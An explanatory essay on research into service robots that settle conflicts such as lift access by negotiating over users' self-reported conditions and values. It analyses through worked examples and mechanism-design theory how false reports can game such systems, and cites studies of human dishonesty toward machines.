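# Should a robot take its users' word about their needs and values?

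## How a robot comes to rely on what its users tell it

Service robots work in public buildings such as airports, hospitals and shopping centres, where they guide visitors, fetch things and push wheelchairs. They share lifts and corridors, and two people may want the same robot at once, so someone has to wait. Engineers have mostly treated these conflicts as a scheduling problem, using fixed priorities or a central controller. Since 2023, a group of researchers centred on the University of L'Aquila in Italy has been developing an alternative in which robots settle conflicts according to the needs and moral views of the people they serve. A robot can sense few of those needs and none of those views, so it learns about them mostly from what users tell it.

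*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) explains its system with an example set in an airport. Two robots, each pushing a passenger in a wheelchair, need the same lift, which has room for one wheelchair and one robot. Alice is an athlete with a leg injury. Bob is elderly, and his flight is about to board. Both have used a phone app to tell their robots which conditions currently apply to them and how much weight they think such conditions deserve when people compete for something. Both have also scanned their boarding cards. The robots exchange a few messages, and Alice's robot gives way because Alice said that people in an emergency should go first.

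Alice and Bob do not discuss any of this, though they could. Memon and colleagues allow for users taking back control and settling the matter themselves. But the two may share no language, be shy, or have a condition that makes talking hard. In other uses of the idea, they would be in different vehicles.

### From a parking space to a lift

The idea began with vehicles. In a short proposal, *Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!*, Memon, Scoccia and colleagues (2023) imagined two connected cars competing for the nearest parking space at a hospital, each with a passenger who has an emergency. Each car carries a list of its passenger's ethical principles in order of importance. The cars trade offers until they find one that respects the most important principles on both lists. If no option respects every principle, a car looks for the least bad violation. If they still find nothing,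 they follow the car park's rules. The proposal included an architecture and a formula but no working system.

A later poster, *A High-level Architecture of an Automated Context-aware Ethics-based Negotiation Approach*, added the setting and the user's condition as factors. RobEthiChor then replaced the ordered list with numerical grades. Its designers built it on the Robot Operating System, a common software base for robots, and ran it on real robots.

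*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, June 2026) moved the negotiation inside a single robot. The robot is helping one person when a second interrupts with another request. It takes each user's side in turn, using one user's conditions to make an offer and the other user's values to judge it. It also settles a larger question than the airport robots do, because it decides whose errand to pursue at all, while they decide only which of them performs one task first before both carry on. Unlike the airport robots, it holds the complete data of both users.

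### Law, house rules and personal values

All of these systems borrow a distinction that the philosopher Luciano Floridi draws in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018). Hard ethics is moral reasoning that "makes or shapes the law", including reasoning that challenges existing law. His examples are the dismantling of apartheid and Iceland's requirement that employers prove they pay men and women equally. Soft ethics covers the same moral questions but concerns what one ought to do beyond complying with existing regulation. Floridi was thinking chiefly of companies and governments.

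The robot researchers use the terms more simply. They use "hard ethics" to mean the law and the rules of the place where the robot works, which bind it whatever its users want, and "soft ethics" to mean each user's personal values. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe hard ethics as an envelope within which several courses of action are defensible. No regulation determines which one the robot should take, and people's preferences may decide it.

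When two airport robots fail to agree, they resort to what Memon and colleagues, simplifying Floridi's term, call hard ethics. Their example is first come, first served. This is a house rule that whoever runs the building could replace, not a law or what Floridi meant by hard ethics. A good share of conflicts end this way, so the choice of rule matters more than the label suggests.

### How the robot scores a request

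Four terms describe the procedure. A user's status is the set of conditions the user says apply to them now, such as injured, elderly or late for a flight; each is either true or false. An ethical profile is the set of grades a user gives to reasons for letting someone go first. An offer is a request to go first, plus the conditions disclosed so far to support it. The default rule, usually first come, first served, is the one the robot follows when negotiation ends without agreement.

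Grades depend on the setting. For the airport, Alice gives 2 to old age, 3 to injury and 5 to an emergency, but for a hospital she raises injury to 4. In the hospital version, she and Bob meet in a narrow corridor, and this time Bob's robot lets her through because in a hospital he puts an injured person's medical needs before his own. Memon and colleagues assume the profiles already exist and point to earlier work that builds them from questionnaires, surveys, product reviews or social media. Reichert and colleagues add that a robot could start with standard values and adjust them using feedback.

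When a robot receives an offer, it works out a score:

score = (its own user's grades for the conditions the sender has disclosed, added up) − (the same user's grades for that user's own full status, added up)

It accepts if the score is above zero. A score of exactly zero means refusal.

Both halves of the subtraction use the grades of the receiver's user. So when Bob makes Alice an offer, her robot judges it only by her values. Bob's values are used when Alice makes an offer and his robot has to judge it. The robots exchange only conditions, never profiles.

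In the airport, Bob's robot opens by disclosing that he is elderly. Alice grades old age 2 and her own injury 3, so her robot computes 2 − 3 = −1 and refuses. Her status also includes anxiety, but the published table lists no grade for it, so only the injury counts here. Her robot then makes a counteroffer, disclosing the injury. Bob's robot refuses because his flight has changed gate and is boarding shortly, and it repeats its request with this emergency added. Alice's grades for old age and emergency total 7, so her robot computes 7 − 3 = 4 and accepts.

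The comparison is uneven because it sets only what the sender has disclosed so far against everything in the status of the receiver's user, including conditions the sender has not seen and may never see. A robot can therefore refuse an offer because of a claim that nobody outside it has had a chance to question.

### Round by round

The robots take turns, and each new offer contains all the earlier conditions plus one more. Memon and colleagues chose this for privacy, so that a user reveals no more than necessary to win. A robot first discloses the conditions with the highest grades, which must mean those given by its own user, since it has no access to the other profile. Once it runs out of conditions, it sends an empty offer and keeps listening. It quits only when it has nothing left to send and the other robot has just sent an empty offer too. The process therefore always ends, and each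 robot can present all of its user's conditions if needed.

The single robot follows the same alternation with a different stopping rule. Reichert and colleagues reuse the names Alice and Bob for two other people, in a shopping centre. Alice has a small child with her and urgently needs a bathroom, and the robot is guiding her there when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to the pharmacy. Their profiles look like this:

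| Reason to give precedence | Alice's grade | Bob's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Has a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled | 2 | 3 |
| In urgency | 3 | 3 |
| Has a health condition | 5 | 3 |
| Has crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The interrupting user always makes the first offer, so the robot begins by disclosing Bob's age on his behalf. By Alice's values, this offer scores 2 − (4 + 3) = −5, which is a refusal. The robot then speaks for Alice. If it discloses the child first, the offer scores 5 − 4 = 1 by Bob's own values, so the negotiation ends and Alice keeps the robot.

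Suppose instead that the robot had begun with Alice's urgency. That would score 3 − 4 = −1, and because Bob has only one condition to disclose, the published rule would end the negotiation before the robot mentioned the child. Under the airport rule, the robot would have gone on to mention the child and won the point. Alice would still get the robot's help here, because the default rule favors whoever was first. If she had been the one interrupting, she would have lost that help because of the order in which the robot mentioned two true facts.

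In either design, emergencies that fall under hard ethics override the negotiation at any stage, and the robot then follows its built-in behaviour.

### What the experiments measured

To test RobEthiChor, Memon and colleagues invented ten personas and graded 12 reasons for giving way from 1 to 5 on each persona's behalf, with separate grades for an airport and a hospital. Each of the 45 possible pairs negotiated four times in each setting, for a total of 180 negotiations per setting, with variations in which robot served whom and which one made the first offer. Beforehand, one researcher worked out by hand what the result should be for every pair, and a second independently did the same as a check.

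The robots produced the expected result every time. They reached agreement in 140 of 180 airport runs (77.8%) and 132 of 180 hospital runs (73.3%). Negotiations took 0.672 seconds on average and never much more than one second. For 16 of the 45 pairs, the result differed between the airport and the hospital, as one would hope from a system meant to respond to context.

The 73% is the share of runs that ended in agreement, not a success rate, since the runs without agreement also matched the hand calculation. In those runs neither persona's values favoured the other person, so the default rule decided the conflict. The researchers suspect that the narrow scale of grades reduced the number of agreements, because it leaves the scores close together.

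The order of offers never changed the winner in these runs, though under the formula it could. If Alice thinks Bob's needs outweigh hers, and Bob thinks hers outweigh his, each robot is ready to accept the other's offer, so the first to make an offer gets the lift. No pair of personas deferred to each other enough for this to happen.

The team also tested the system well beyond ordinary use, on randomly generated users with up to 300 graded reasons. With 100 reasons and every condition switched on, a negotiation on the robots took 11.5 seconds on average, mostly because more conditions mean more rounds of messages. Memon and colleagues consider such users unrealistic, noting that some would have to be both children and elderly. The negotiations still ran, and the formula does not check whether a status is possible or true.

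Reichert and colleagues used a similar design on a smaller scale. They made up ten users, each with up to ten possible conditions and with grades for six reasons. For each of the 45 pairs, they worked out the right outcome by hand with each user in turn as the one interrupting, which gave 90 cases. The software gave the same answer in every case. The test ran on a laptop, with a simulated robot standing in front of two rooms, one for each request, and its choice of room showed whom it had decided to serve. Apart from a few outliers, decisions took between about 1 and 1.6 seconds, including about a second to load the second user's data.

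A perfect score of this kind is good evidence that the software does what the users' stated conditions and values imply, quickly and without mixing up whose values are whose. It is not evidence that the robot ought to rely on those statements. In both studies, the "ground truth" is the answer the formula should give for a status that the researchers wrote down. The personas are invented, so there is no real injury to check a statement against. If the researchers had meant one of the ten to be lying about an injury, and had written that injury into the status, the hand calculation and the robot would both have included it, and they would still have matched perfectly.

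Real users might also fill in their profiles quite differently from researchers imagining them. Neither team has collected profiles from the public yet, though both say they want to. Memon and colleagues list this among the threats to their findings.

### What the designers say about false reports

Deference means acting on a user's report as if it were true, without checking or discounting it. Most, but not all, of what these robots do is deference. In the airport case, the outcome depends on Alice's injury, Bob's age and Bob's flight. The robot learns about the flight from Bob's boarding card and from following the itinerary, so Bob could not easily invent it. It learns about the injury and the age from what Alice and Bob selected in an app.

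A status can mislead because the user overclaims, by reporting a condition they don't have or exaggerating one, or because they withhold a condition they do have. The designers give users the right to withhold. In RobEthiChor, a user may decline to disclose any condition. Reichert and colleagues also let users opt out, but warn them that the robot will not take the missing information into account and that their service may change as a result. The designers give no such right to overclaim, but little prevents it. Memon and colleagues describe the negotiation as "collaborative (not adversarial)" and do not discuss users who lie.

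Reichert and colleagues do discuss them, in a footnote and in a paragraph on future work. Their robot has a fixed list of emergency categories. It infers some through its sensors, while others need outside verification, such as a scan of the boarding pass to confirm that a flight is about to leave. The scan is a check, meaning an inspection by the robot or its operator of whether a reported condition is true. The pass is evidence, meaning something that a user with the condition can show and a user without it cannot, or can show less easily. Reichert and colleagues argue that this arrangement limits users' opportunities to deceive the robot. For everything outside the list, they assume a cooperative environment in which users trust the robot. They leave fully strategic users to later work and name some tools that might help: reasoning that allows for uncertainty about what users say, probabilities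 for claims that nobody can verify, and trust that rises or falls with experience.

Age, fatigue, anxiety, most injuries and the whole ethical profile may well fall outside the list. No document can confirm how much somebody cares about small children in the way a boarding pass can confirm a departure time. For values, Reichert and colleagues argue instead that the system does not favour the person who sets the grades, because each grade applies to everyone. If Bob gives 5 to small children, any user with a child benefits when the robot takes Bob's side of the comparison. This argument is reasonable for a user who chose the grades without thinking about their own status, but an app that collects both on the same phone makes it easy for users to consider their status when they choose.

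The privacy rules are sensible, but they remove some of the ordinary protections against lying. In a queue, someone who claims to have a bad leg must do so in front of other people, who may remember it. When a single robot handles the negotiation, users never learn what the others have claimed, so they cannot object to it. All of these robots also delete personal information once the negotiation or journey is over, so if a passenger reports one injury on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, the robot has no record of the first claim.

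Autili and colleagues, some of whom are also on the RobEthiChor team, treat it as an open research question how a system can update its picture of people's ethical preferences "without enabling manipulation or violating privacy".

### The same question in economics

Economists call systems of this kind mechanisms. *The Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, by Andrä and Broll, traces the study of mechanisms to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and rules fixed in advance assign an outcome to every possible set of messages. Put simply, a mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome, together with any checks, penalties or payments that go with it. Sealed-bid auctions are mechanisms, and so is RobEthiChor. Its reports are the statuses and profiles, its rule is the scoring formula with its rounds and default, and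 its outcome is a place in front of the lift or behind it.

Much of the early work studied how much information such systems need and set aside the question of why anyone would supply it honestly. Hurwicz addressed that question in 1972 with incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if no one can do better by misreporting than by telling the truth. Even a selfish participant who has thought it through will then tell the truth, because they have nothing to gain by lying.

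In a direct mechanism, the simplest kind to analyse, people disclose their private information. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mechanism design theory* explains that, by the revelation principle, anyone looking for a good rule need only study direct mechanisms in which truthful reporting is each participant's best course. RobEthiChor and its single-robot successor collect private information from users in this way, but neither team claims or tries to prove that telling the truth is a user's best course. The formula gives some reason to doubt it, since each further condition a user ticks normally adds to that user's side of the sum.

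## Which false reports pay, and why a better formula does not stop them

Some false reports get a user the robot, some make no difference, and some lose the user a turn that the truth would have won. The shopping-centre example from Reichert and colleagues shows all three outcomes and is small enough to check by hand. Alice, who has a small child with her and an urgent errand, is using the robot when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts.

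The calculations here follow RobEthiChor's rules, under which each party starts by disclosing the conditions that the user's own profile grades highest, and keeps listening once it has nothing left to disclose. Negotiations end sooner under the rules of Reichert and colleagues, who write that a user with no further conditions quits. Under their printed formula, a user may even quit with one condition still undisclosed.

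### Bob adds to his status

If Bob tells the truth, Alice keeps the robot, and both profiles favour her. In each pair of numbers below, the second is the total that the claim has to beat. Bob can change the result by inventing conditions, though one is not enough:

| What Bob reports | Bob's full claim, by Alice's grades | Alice's full claim, by Bob's grades | Who gets the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
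| Elderly (the truth) | 2 against 7 | 8 against 4 | Alice |
| Elderly, health condition | 7 against 7 | 8 against 7 | Alice |
| Elderly, health condition, disability | 9 against 7 | 8 against 10 | Bob |

In the second row, Bob invents an illness, a well-chosen lie because Alice grades health conditions 5, higher than anything else. The robot first discloses Bob's age, which fails. It then responds with Alice's child. That argument won when Bob was honest, but it now fails 5 to 7 because the invented illness also counts in Bob's own total. Next, the robot adds the illness to Bob's claim. This ties the scores at 7, which counts as a refusal. Finally, it adds Alice's urgency to her claim, and she wins 8 to 7.

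When Bob also invents a disability, his total rises to 10, which Alice's two true conditions can no longer beat. The robot refuses her full claim, makes Bob's third offer and accepts it at 9 against 7. Each false condition therefore helps Bob twice, by strengthening his claim and by raising the total that Alice's claim has to beat.

One false condition would not get Bob the robot. Alice grades nothing above 5, so that condition and his age together give him at most 7. But he can find the pair that works without knowing her grades if he just keeps ticking boxes.

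The outcome here depends on the stopping rule. Under the formula that Reichert and colleagues print, Alice would quit when she received Bob's second offer, before he could make his third, and the default rule would leave her with the robot. Under their description in words, she would carry on and lose. Even the printed formula gives little protection, because Bob could leave out his age and claim only a health condition and an urgent errand, which would beat her by 8 to 7 in the second round.

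### Bob adjusts his values

Suppose the robot is serving Bob and Alice interrupts. If everyone is honest, the robot opens with her child, which scores 5 against 4 by Bob's grades, so Alice gets the robot.

Bob can prevent this without saying anything untrue about himself. He lowers his grade for small children from 5 to 1, so Alice's claim based on her child fails, 1 against 4. Bob's claim based on his age still fails by Alice's grades. Alice's full claim, based on both her child and urgency, is also refused because it only ties, 4 against 4. Neither has anything left to disclose, so the default rule applies and Bob keeps the robot because he had it first.

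A false grade from Bob can only make his side harder to persuade. It doesn't strengthen his own claim, because the robot judges that claim by Alice's grades. If Bob had been the one interrupting, the same false grade would have gained him nothing here, because the negotiation would have failed and the robot would have stayed with Alice.

Reichert and colleagues reply that each grade applies to everyone, but that does not help here. Bob's 1 would count against a child of his own too, but he has no child with him. He could also grade old age 5 and each of the other five reasons 1. Someone who was not elderly but had all five other conditions would then score 5 against his 5, and the robot would refuse. Only an elderly person with at least one other condition could outscore him. Bob's standard would still be the same for everyone, but he would have chosen it because he knew his own condition.

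The reply works for people who must choose their grades before they know their own status. Marking down small children is then a gamble, since the user might have a grandchild with them next week. Memon and colleagues let users create a profile once and reuse it in other places, which could have this effect if the app refused later edits, but their software accepts updates. Locking the profile would also work better for conditions that users can't predict months ahead, such as being late for a flight, than for ones they can, such as Bob's old age.

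Bob need not feel that he is lying. A tired old man who wants to keep the robot may sincerely come to believe that parents with small children manage well enough. He would then not be hiding a true grade, and the robot would be deferring to a value that had changed to suit his situation.

### Alice keeps a condition back

Alice interrupts Bob again but doesn't tell the robot about the child, perhaps because she thinks a shop shouldn't record that. Her urgency scores 3 against 4 by Bob's grades, and his age scores 2 against 3 by hers, so both refuse and Bob keeps the robot. If Alice had mentioned the child, she would have won with her first offer.

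So the formula puts Alice at a disadvantage for keeping her most important need private, and it gives Bob no reason to doubt an account of her needs that leaves it out. Whether the robot may infer anything from her silence is a separate problem, but unlike a user who invents conditions, a user who keeps quiet here harms herself.

### Why one more condition never hurts

That last claim has a short proof. Suppose a user with at least one true condition adds a false one, and the robot will disclose the false one last. Suppose also that no grade is below zero and that everything the other user reports stays fixed.

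The false condition raises the liar's total or leaves it unchanged, so the liar's side still refuses every offer it would have refused before. It also gives the liar one extra offer at the end. The earlier offers go out in the same order and get the same answers, because the other side judges them by the same grades and conditions.

Compare this with what would have happened had the user been honest:

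- If one of the honest offers would have won, it still wins, because the liar's side accepts nothing earlier that it would have refused.
- If the honest user would have given way, the lie cannot make the result any worse.
- If the negotiation would have failed, there is now one more offer to consider. It may win. If it doesn't, the default rule gives the same result as before.

The liar is never worse off. The same proof shows that a user can never gain by withholding the condition that the robot would have disclosed last.

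The proof depends on its assumptions. Memon and colleagues allow a condition to count against a task by subtracting its grade, so inventing such a condition could backfire, although all the grades in their worked example are positive. A false condition disclosed early may also delay a stronger true one, but a careful liar can prevent this by giving the false one a low grade. The proof also needs RobEthiChor's stopping rule. Under the other rule, a user who would have kept the robot by quitting early might stay in because he has one more condition to disclose, and then receive the offer that beats him.

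Users can learn the habit without following the proof. Suppose Alice and Bob both tick all six boxes, and each user's six grades add up to 19. The last offer on each side is then 19 against 19, so every offer fails and the default rule decides. Neither user would gain by being the only one to go back to the truth. If the user being served did so, the other would take the robot, and if the interrupting user did so, the robot would still stay where it was.

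Reichert and colleagues met this pattern when testing their software's speed. They remark that with every condition switched on, agreements are unlikely "because all offers carry the same weight", and they call the case unrealistic. That is true if users are honest, but once users learn that ticking an extra condition has no penalty, the system can be expected to end up there. It would then serve users in order of arrival while storing false medical information about them.

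### Any other formula has the same problem

Changing the formula, an engineer's natural response, can make lying easier. Bob needed two lies to win under the original rule, but he would need only one under either of the two changes below. Suppose the designers, worried about padded lists, count only each user's strongest condition. Bob would then report a health condition and leave out his age. Alice grades health 5 and her child 4, so he would win with his first offer. If the designers average the grades instead of adding them, the same lie beats her by 5 to 3.5.

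Other formulas that rely on users' reports can fail in the same way. Suppose every user wants to go first, making a report takes no effort or money, nobody checks the reports, no money changes hands, and the users will never meet again. Then no rule that uses their reports to set the order can make honesty the best choice for everyone.

To see why, hold the other users' reports fixed and let p(r) stand for a user's chance of going first after making the report r. Let v stand for how much going first is worth to that user. Someone in pain may have a larger v than someone who is merely impatient, but v is above zero for both. What the user can expect to gain is

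v × p(r)

This is largest when p(r) is largest, whatever the size of v. So everyone, needy or not, prefers the report that gives them the best chance.

Suppose the rule makes honesty optimal for everyone, and take any two statuses, s and t. A user whose true status is s must not gain by claiming t, so p(s) must be at least as large as p(t). Swapping s and t shows that p(t) must also be at least as large as p(s), so the two chances are equal. Since s and t could be any statuses, every report gives the same chance. The argument also holds for ethical profiles, or for a status and a profile together.

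With two users, this means that neither report can affect either user's chance of going first. Neither user's chance can depend on that user's own report. Because one of them must go first, Alice's chance is one minus Bob's, so it cannot depend on Bob's report either.

This argument does not depend on grades, sums or rounds of offers, so it applies equally to a panel of ethicists who set the weights and to a language model that reads a paragraph about each user's day. Replacing a single report with a long negotiation does not help either, because by the revelation principle, a rule based on asking people for the truth can reproduce any equilibrium of the longer procedure.

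If users can only guess what the others will report, the argument applies only to their average chance. The result in a particular case may then vary with the reports, but reporting a greater need still cannot improve a user's chance on average. The argument also allows one person's report to help decide between the others when there are three or more users. For example, a robot could use Carol's values to choose between Alice and Bob, provided that nothing Carol said affected her own turn. That would solve the problem of Bob marking down small children, but not the problem of his invented illness, because Carol doesn't know whether he is ill.

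The result is that if reports affect the outcome, some users will have something to gain from a false one, and the designers cannot remove that incentive by changing the formula. This does not mean that everyone will lie, or that a formula like RobEthiChor's will usually give the wrong answer.

### What a lottery or a queue would lose

Only rules that ignore users' reports withstand false ones. A lottery gives each user a fixed chance, and a queue serves people in the order they arrive, which the robot can observe. Neither gives users a reason to invent an illness or requires the sensitive information they now have to hand over.

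Methods that ignore users' reports cannot respond to needs that only the user knows about. In the shopping centre, Alice's grades favour her by 7 to 2, and Bob's also favour her, by 8 to 4. A fair coin would still give Bob the robot half the time, against the stated values of both. If Bob would be glad to let a parent with a small child go first, a coin toss could not take that into account either, and he would have to speak to Alice himself.

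A lottery is also badly suited to interruptions. If every interruption led to a new toss, a user interrupted three times would have only a one in eight chance of keeping the robot throughout. People would soon learn to ask again after losing.

A queue avoids this, but with a single robot, no interruption ever succeeds unless it falls under a separate emergency rule. Reichert and colleagues built their system specifically to decide when an interruption should succeed. A queue also favours people who can get there early, and someone with an injured leg may be slower. People can also compete by arriving sooner and waiting longer, which takes up their time.

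Still, a formula that some people abuse should be compared with a lottery. In a series of conflicts where one user is plainly needier than the other, the formula always picks the needier user if everyone is honest, while a coin does so half the time. If some of the less needy users lie and win, the formula still does better than the coin as long as fewer than half of them do so. A system that fails the test of incentive compatibility can therefore still be worth having, depending on how people behave.

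### Postmen who lie about their letters

Computer scientists have studied lying negotiators since the 1980s, and some of their results look more hopeful. In *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) imagined two postmen, A and B, who start at the same post office, each with a bag of letters. Each cares only about how far he has to walk. Before setting out, they may exchange letters so that both walk less. If they can't agree, each delivers his own. The benefit of a deal to each postman is the distance it saves him compared with having no deal.

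To negotiate, each must first announce which letters he has. The paper's question is whether he should tell the truth.

In one example, the streets form a loop eight blocks long. B has a letter for an address halfway around the loop from the post office. A has two letters, one for an address one block from the post office and the other for an address three blocks away in the other direction. Working alone, each would have to walk eight blocks. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who walks the whole loop with all the letters, and each saves four blocks on average.

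Now A hides the letter for the nearby address. He appears to need only six blocks for his remaining letter, so he can refuse any deal that makes him walk the eight blocks round to B's address and back. The only sensible deal left is for B to take both declared letters, since B can pass A's address on his way round. A then walks one block to deliver the hidden letter and one block back, so he saves six blocks instead of four.

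A can also gain by inventing a letter. In another example, both postmen have letters for a near address and a far one, in different directions. If they are honest, they toss a coin to decide who goes to the near address, and each saves three units on average. But if A claims to have another letter for somewhere well beyond the near address, it makes sense to send him that way. He delivers to the near address, goes home and saves four. B cannot tell whether A ever delivered the imaginary letter.

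Both lies depend on the kind of deal the postmen can make, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein let them agree on a weighted coin toss in which the loser delivers everything. On the loop, a postman who hid his nearby letter would have a three-in-eight chance of losing and walking all the way round. If he won, he would still have to deliver the hidden letter himself. He would save 3.75 blocks on average, less than the four he would save by being honest.

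The imaginary letter becomes dangerous for a different reason. If B loses the toss, he has to deliver all the letters, and he will ask A for one that doesn't exist. The 1989 paper assumes an infinite penalty for a discovered lie, so any chance of discovery deters lying. It also assumes that lies can be discovered only during the negotiation, that each postman can verify whether the other has made an agreed delivery, and that neither considers past or future encounters.

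### Which lies pay, and where

The 1989 paper conjectured that no undiscoverable lie would benefit the liar when postmen could use weighted tosses. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, by Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), shows that some can. It distinguishes hiding a task from inventing a phantom task, which the liar cannot produce on request, or a decoy task, which he can. For example, a postman who falsely claims to have a letter for some address can avoid being caught by writing one.

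The answer also depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Work is subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately, as with the postmen. It is concave if, in addition, a new set of tasks never adds more cost to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it, as with database searches that share intermediate results. It is modular if the cost of two combined sets is the sum of their separate costs minus the cost of the tasks they share, as when two offices send faxes and pay only for each connection.

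Deals come in three forms. A fixed division assigns particular tasks to each negotiator. A mixed deal proposes a division and uses a weighted toss to decide who takes which part. In an all-or-nothing deal, the toss decides who does everything. For two negotiators who reach the bargain that maximises the product of their gains, the theorems and examples give these results:

| Kind of work | Kind of deal | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
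|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Fixed division | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive | Mixed | Can pay | Penalty deters it | Can pay |
| Subadditive | All or nothing | Never pays | Penalty deters it | Can pay |
| Concave | Fixed division | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Concave | All or nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
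| Modular | Fixed division | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | All or nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

"Can pay" means that a liar gains in at least one situation of that kind, but not necessarily in all. Each broader class includes the narrower ones, so a lie that can benefit the liar in modular work can also do so in concave and subadditive work.

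Decoys are the hardest lies to stop. Let a be the cost of A's round alone, b the cost of B's and c the cost of delivering everything. Under an all-or-nothing deal that splits the savings equally, A's chance of having to do it all is

(c + a − b) / 2c

In one of the 1996 examples, A's round is 6 units long, B's is 4 and the joint round is 7. A's chance of having to do the joint round is 9/14, and each saves 1.5 units on average. A then adds a decoy letter for an address that doesn't lengthen his own round but makes the joint round appear to be 9 units long. His chance of having to do the joint round falls to 11/18, and if he loses the toss, he skips the decoy. His average saving rises to 1.72 units, while B's falls to 0.5.

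Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that any postman who knows his own round is longer than the other's has such a lie available. It may help him and never harms him, and he doesn't need to know which letters the other has. The same is true of Bob's extra tick, and Bob doesn't even need to know how his status compares with Alice's.

### Why a false condition is easier than a false letter

When the work is concave and deals are all-or-nothing, each postman does best by telling the truth, even though his report affects what happens to him and no money changes hands. This seems to contradict the argument about equal chances. Truth-telling works here because postmen with different letters want different things from the negotiation, and one who claims to have more letters than he does may commit himself to a larger share of the walking.

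If Bob says he has a health problem, he moves closer to the front, and nothing later in the negotiation requires him to do what only someone with a health problem would be willing to do. Alice will never have to take the condition over from him, as B might have to take over a letter, so she won't discover that it doesn't exist. Inventing an illness is therefore as safe as using a decoy, and Bob doesn't have to write a letter to do it.

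The two cases also differ in whether sharing can leave someone worse off. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe their postmen's world as inherently cooperative, because each postman can always deliver his own letters and the other's presence can only help. They put conflicts over resources in a different class and warn that a rule that works well in one class may not work in the other. Alice and Bob are in the second class, because only one of them can have the robot first and the other would have been better off alone.

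One of their concerns does apply directly here. They picture companies agreeing on a standard for their machines, and worry that a designer will then build one that deceives the others. Robots from competing firms might similarly share a building's lifts under an agreed standard. A firm that wanted satisfied customers could have its app suggest a few extra conditions, or add them without asking. The other firms would then have to do the same, or their own customers would wait longer.

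### Four assumptions that can change

The argument about equal chances is valid, so its conclusion can fail only if one of its assumptions is false. Each assumption may already be false in a real building, or a designer may be able to make it false.

The argument assumes that people care only about going first. Many people dislike lying, and some would rather wait than push ahead of someone in greater need. They will not always prefer the report that gives them the best chance of going first, and a robot that took their word might do well without further protection.

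This assumes that nobody checks the reports. The phantom letter shows that even a small chance of exposure can deter false reports when the penalty is large enough, although the infinite penalties a theorem can use would be harder to write into a shopping centre's rules.

The argument above assumes that users give up nothing to make a claim, so the size of v doesn't affect it. The size of v does matter if a claim requires credits, effort or waiting time. If these are worth 5 to each user, and going first is worth 10 to Alice and 2 to Bob, only Alice will make the claim.

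Finally, it assumes that users never meet again and that nobody remembers what they said. This may be nearly true of passengers at a large airport, but not of patients who visit the same clinic every week or residents who share a lift. If the robots kept what these users told them instead of deleting it, a false claim could affect whether anyone believes them later.

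## How far people's honesty can be relied on

If enough people dislike lying, a robot could take their word and still settle most conflicts correctly. Economists and psychologists have measured that dislike many times, usually by asking people to report the result of a die roll or coin flip.

### Lying about a die

A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number to an experimenter, who pays that many dollars. Nobody can prove that a particular participant lied, but lying is easier to detect in a group. The reports will average about 3.5 if everyone is honest and 6 if everyone lies as much as possible. The closer the real average is to 6, the more of the possible gain the group took by lying.

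*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people took about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. In the example above, the average report would be about 4.1. Larger prizes made little difference, though hardly any experiment offered something as valuable as catching a flight.

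An average of a quarter of the possible gain doesn't show how many people lie, because it could come from a few people who always claim a six or from many who add a point now and then. Bob needed two invented conditions to win in the shopping centre, so many small exaggerations might change few of the robot's decisions, while a smaller number of thorough liars could change a lot of them.

Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments on why people hold back from lying. They concluded that people want to be honest and also want others to see them as honest. The first motive should apply whoever is listening, but the second requires an audience whose opinion matters to the speaker, and a phone app may not provide one.

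### A form hears more lies than a person does

In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche tested whether people's honesty depends on who is listening. In 2013 and 2014, they asked 468 people from the participant pool of two Zurich universities to toss a coin ten times, usually at home. Each winning toss paid two Swiss francs, so a participant could earn up to 20 francs (about 20 dollars at the time) in a quarter of an hour.

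Every participant first had contact with an experimenter on Skype, and the experimenters knew everyone's name. The participants then reported their coin tosses in one of four ways, which the researchers assigned at random: speaking to the experimenter on a call without video, typing to the experimenter in a chat, filling in an online form, or calling an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. All of them used the same words, "heads" or "tails", and knew that nobody would ask them questions afterwards.

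If honest people win half their tosses and nobody lies to lose money, the reports reveal the share of losing tosses that the group turned into wins:

cheating rate = 2 × (share of tosses reported as wins) − 1

A group that reports 62% wins has therefore lied about 24% of its losing tosses. The results were as follows, with two figures where the researchers repeated the test a year later:

| How people reported | Who or what received the report | Tosses reported as wins | Cheating rate |
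|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call | Person | 53.5%, then 54.0% | 7.0%, then 8.0% |
| Text chat | Person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Online form | Machine | 62.0%, then 61.3% | 24.0%, then 22.6% |
| Automated voice call | Machine | 60.1% | 20.2% |

People cheated about three times as much on the form as on the call. Maréchal and colleagues think this is because a person is present on the call when the lie is told. Typing doesn't explain the difference, because people also typed in the chat and cheated much less there, and neither does hearing a human voice, because the recordings had little effect. The researchers described the experiment to another 156 people, who expected that with the machine they would feel less watched and care less about making a good impression on the experimenter.

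People also told bigger lies to the machine. If everyone were honest, 5.5% would be expected to report winning eight or more of their ten tosses. That many wins were claimed by 8.4% of people reporting to a person and 20.9% of those reporting to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which sound more believable, were about equally common in both groups. This is a problem for a robot that adds up conditions, because bigger lies are more likely to sway its decision.

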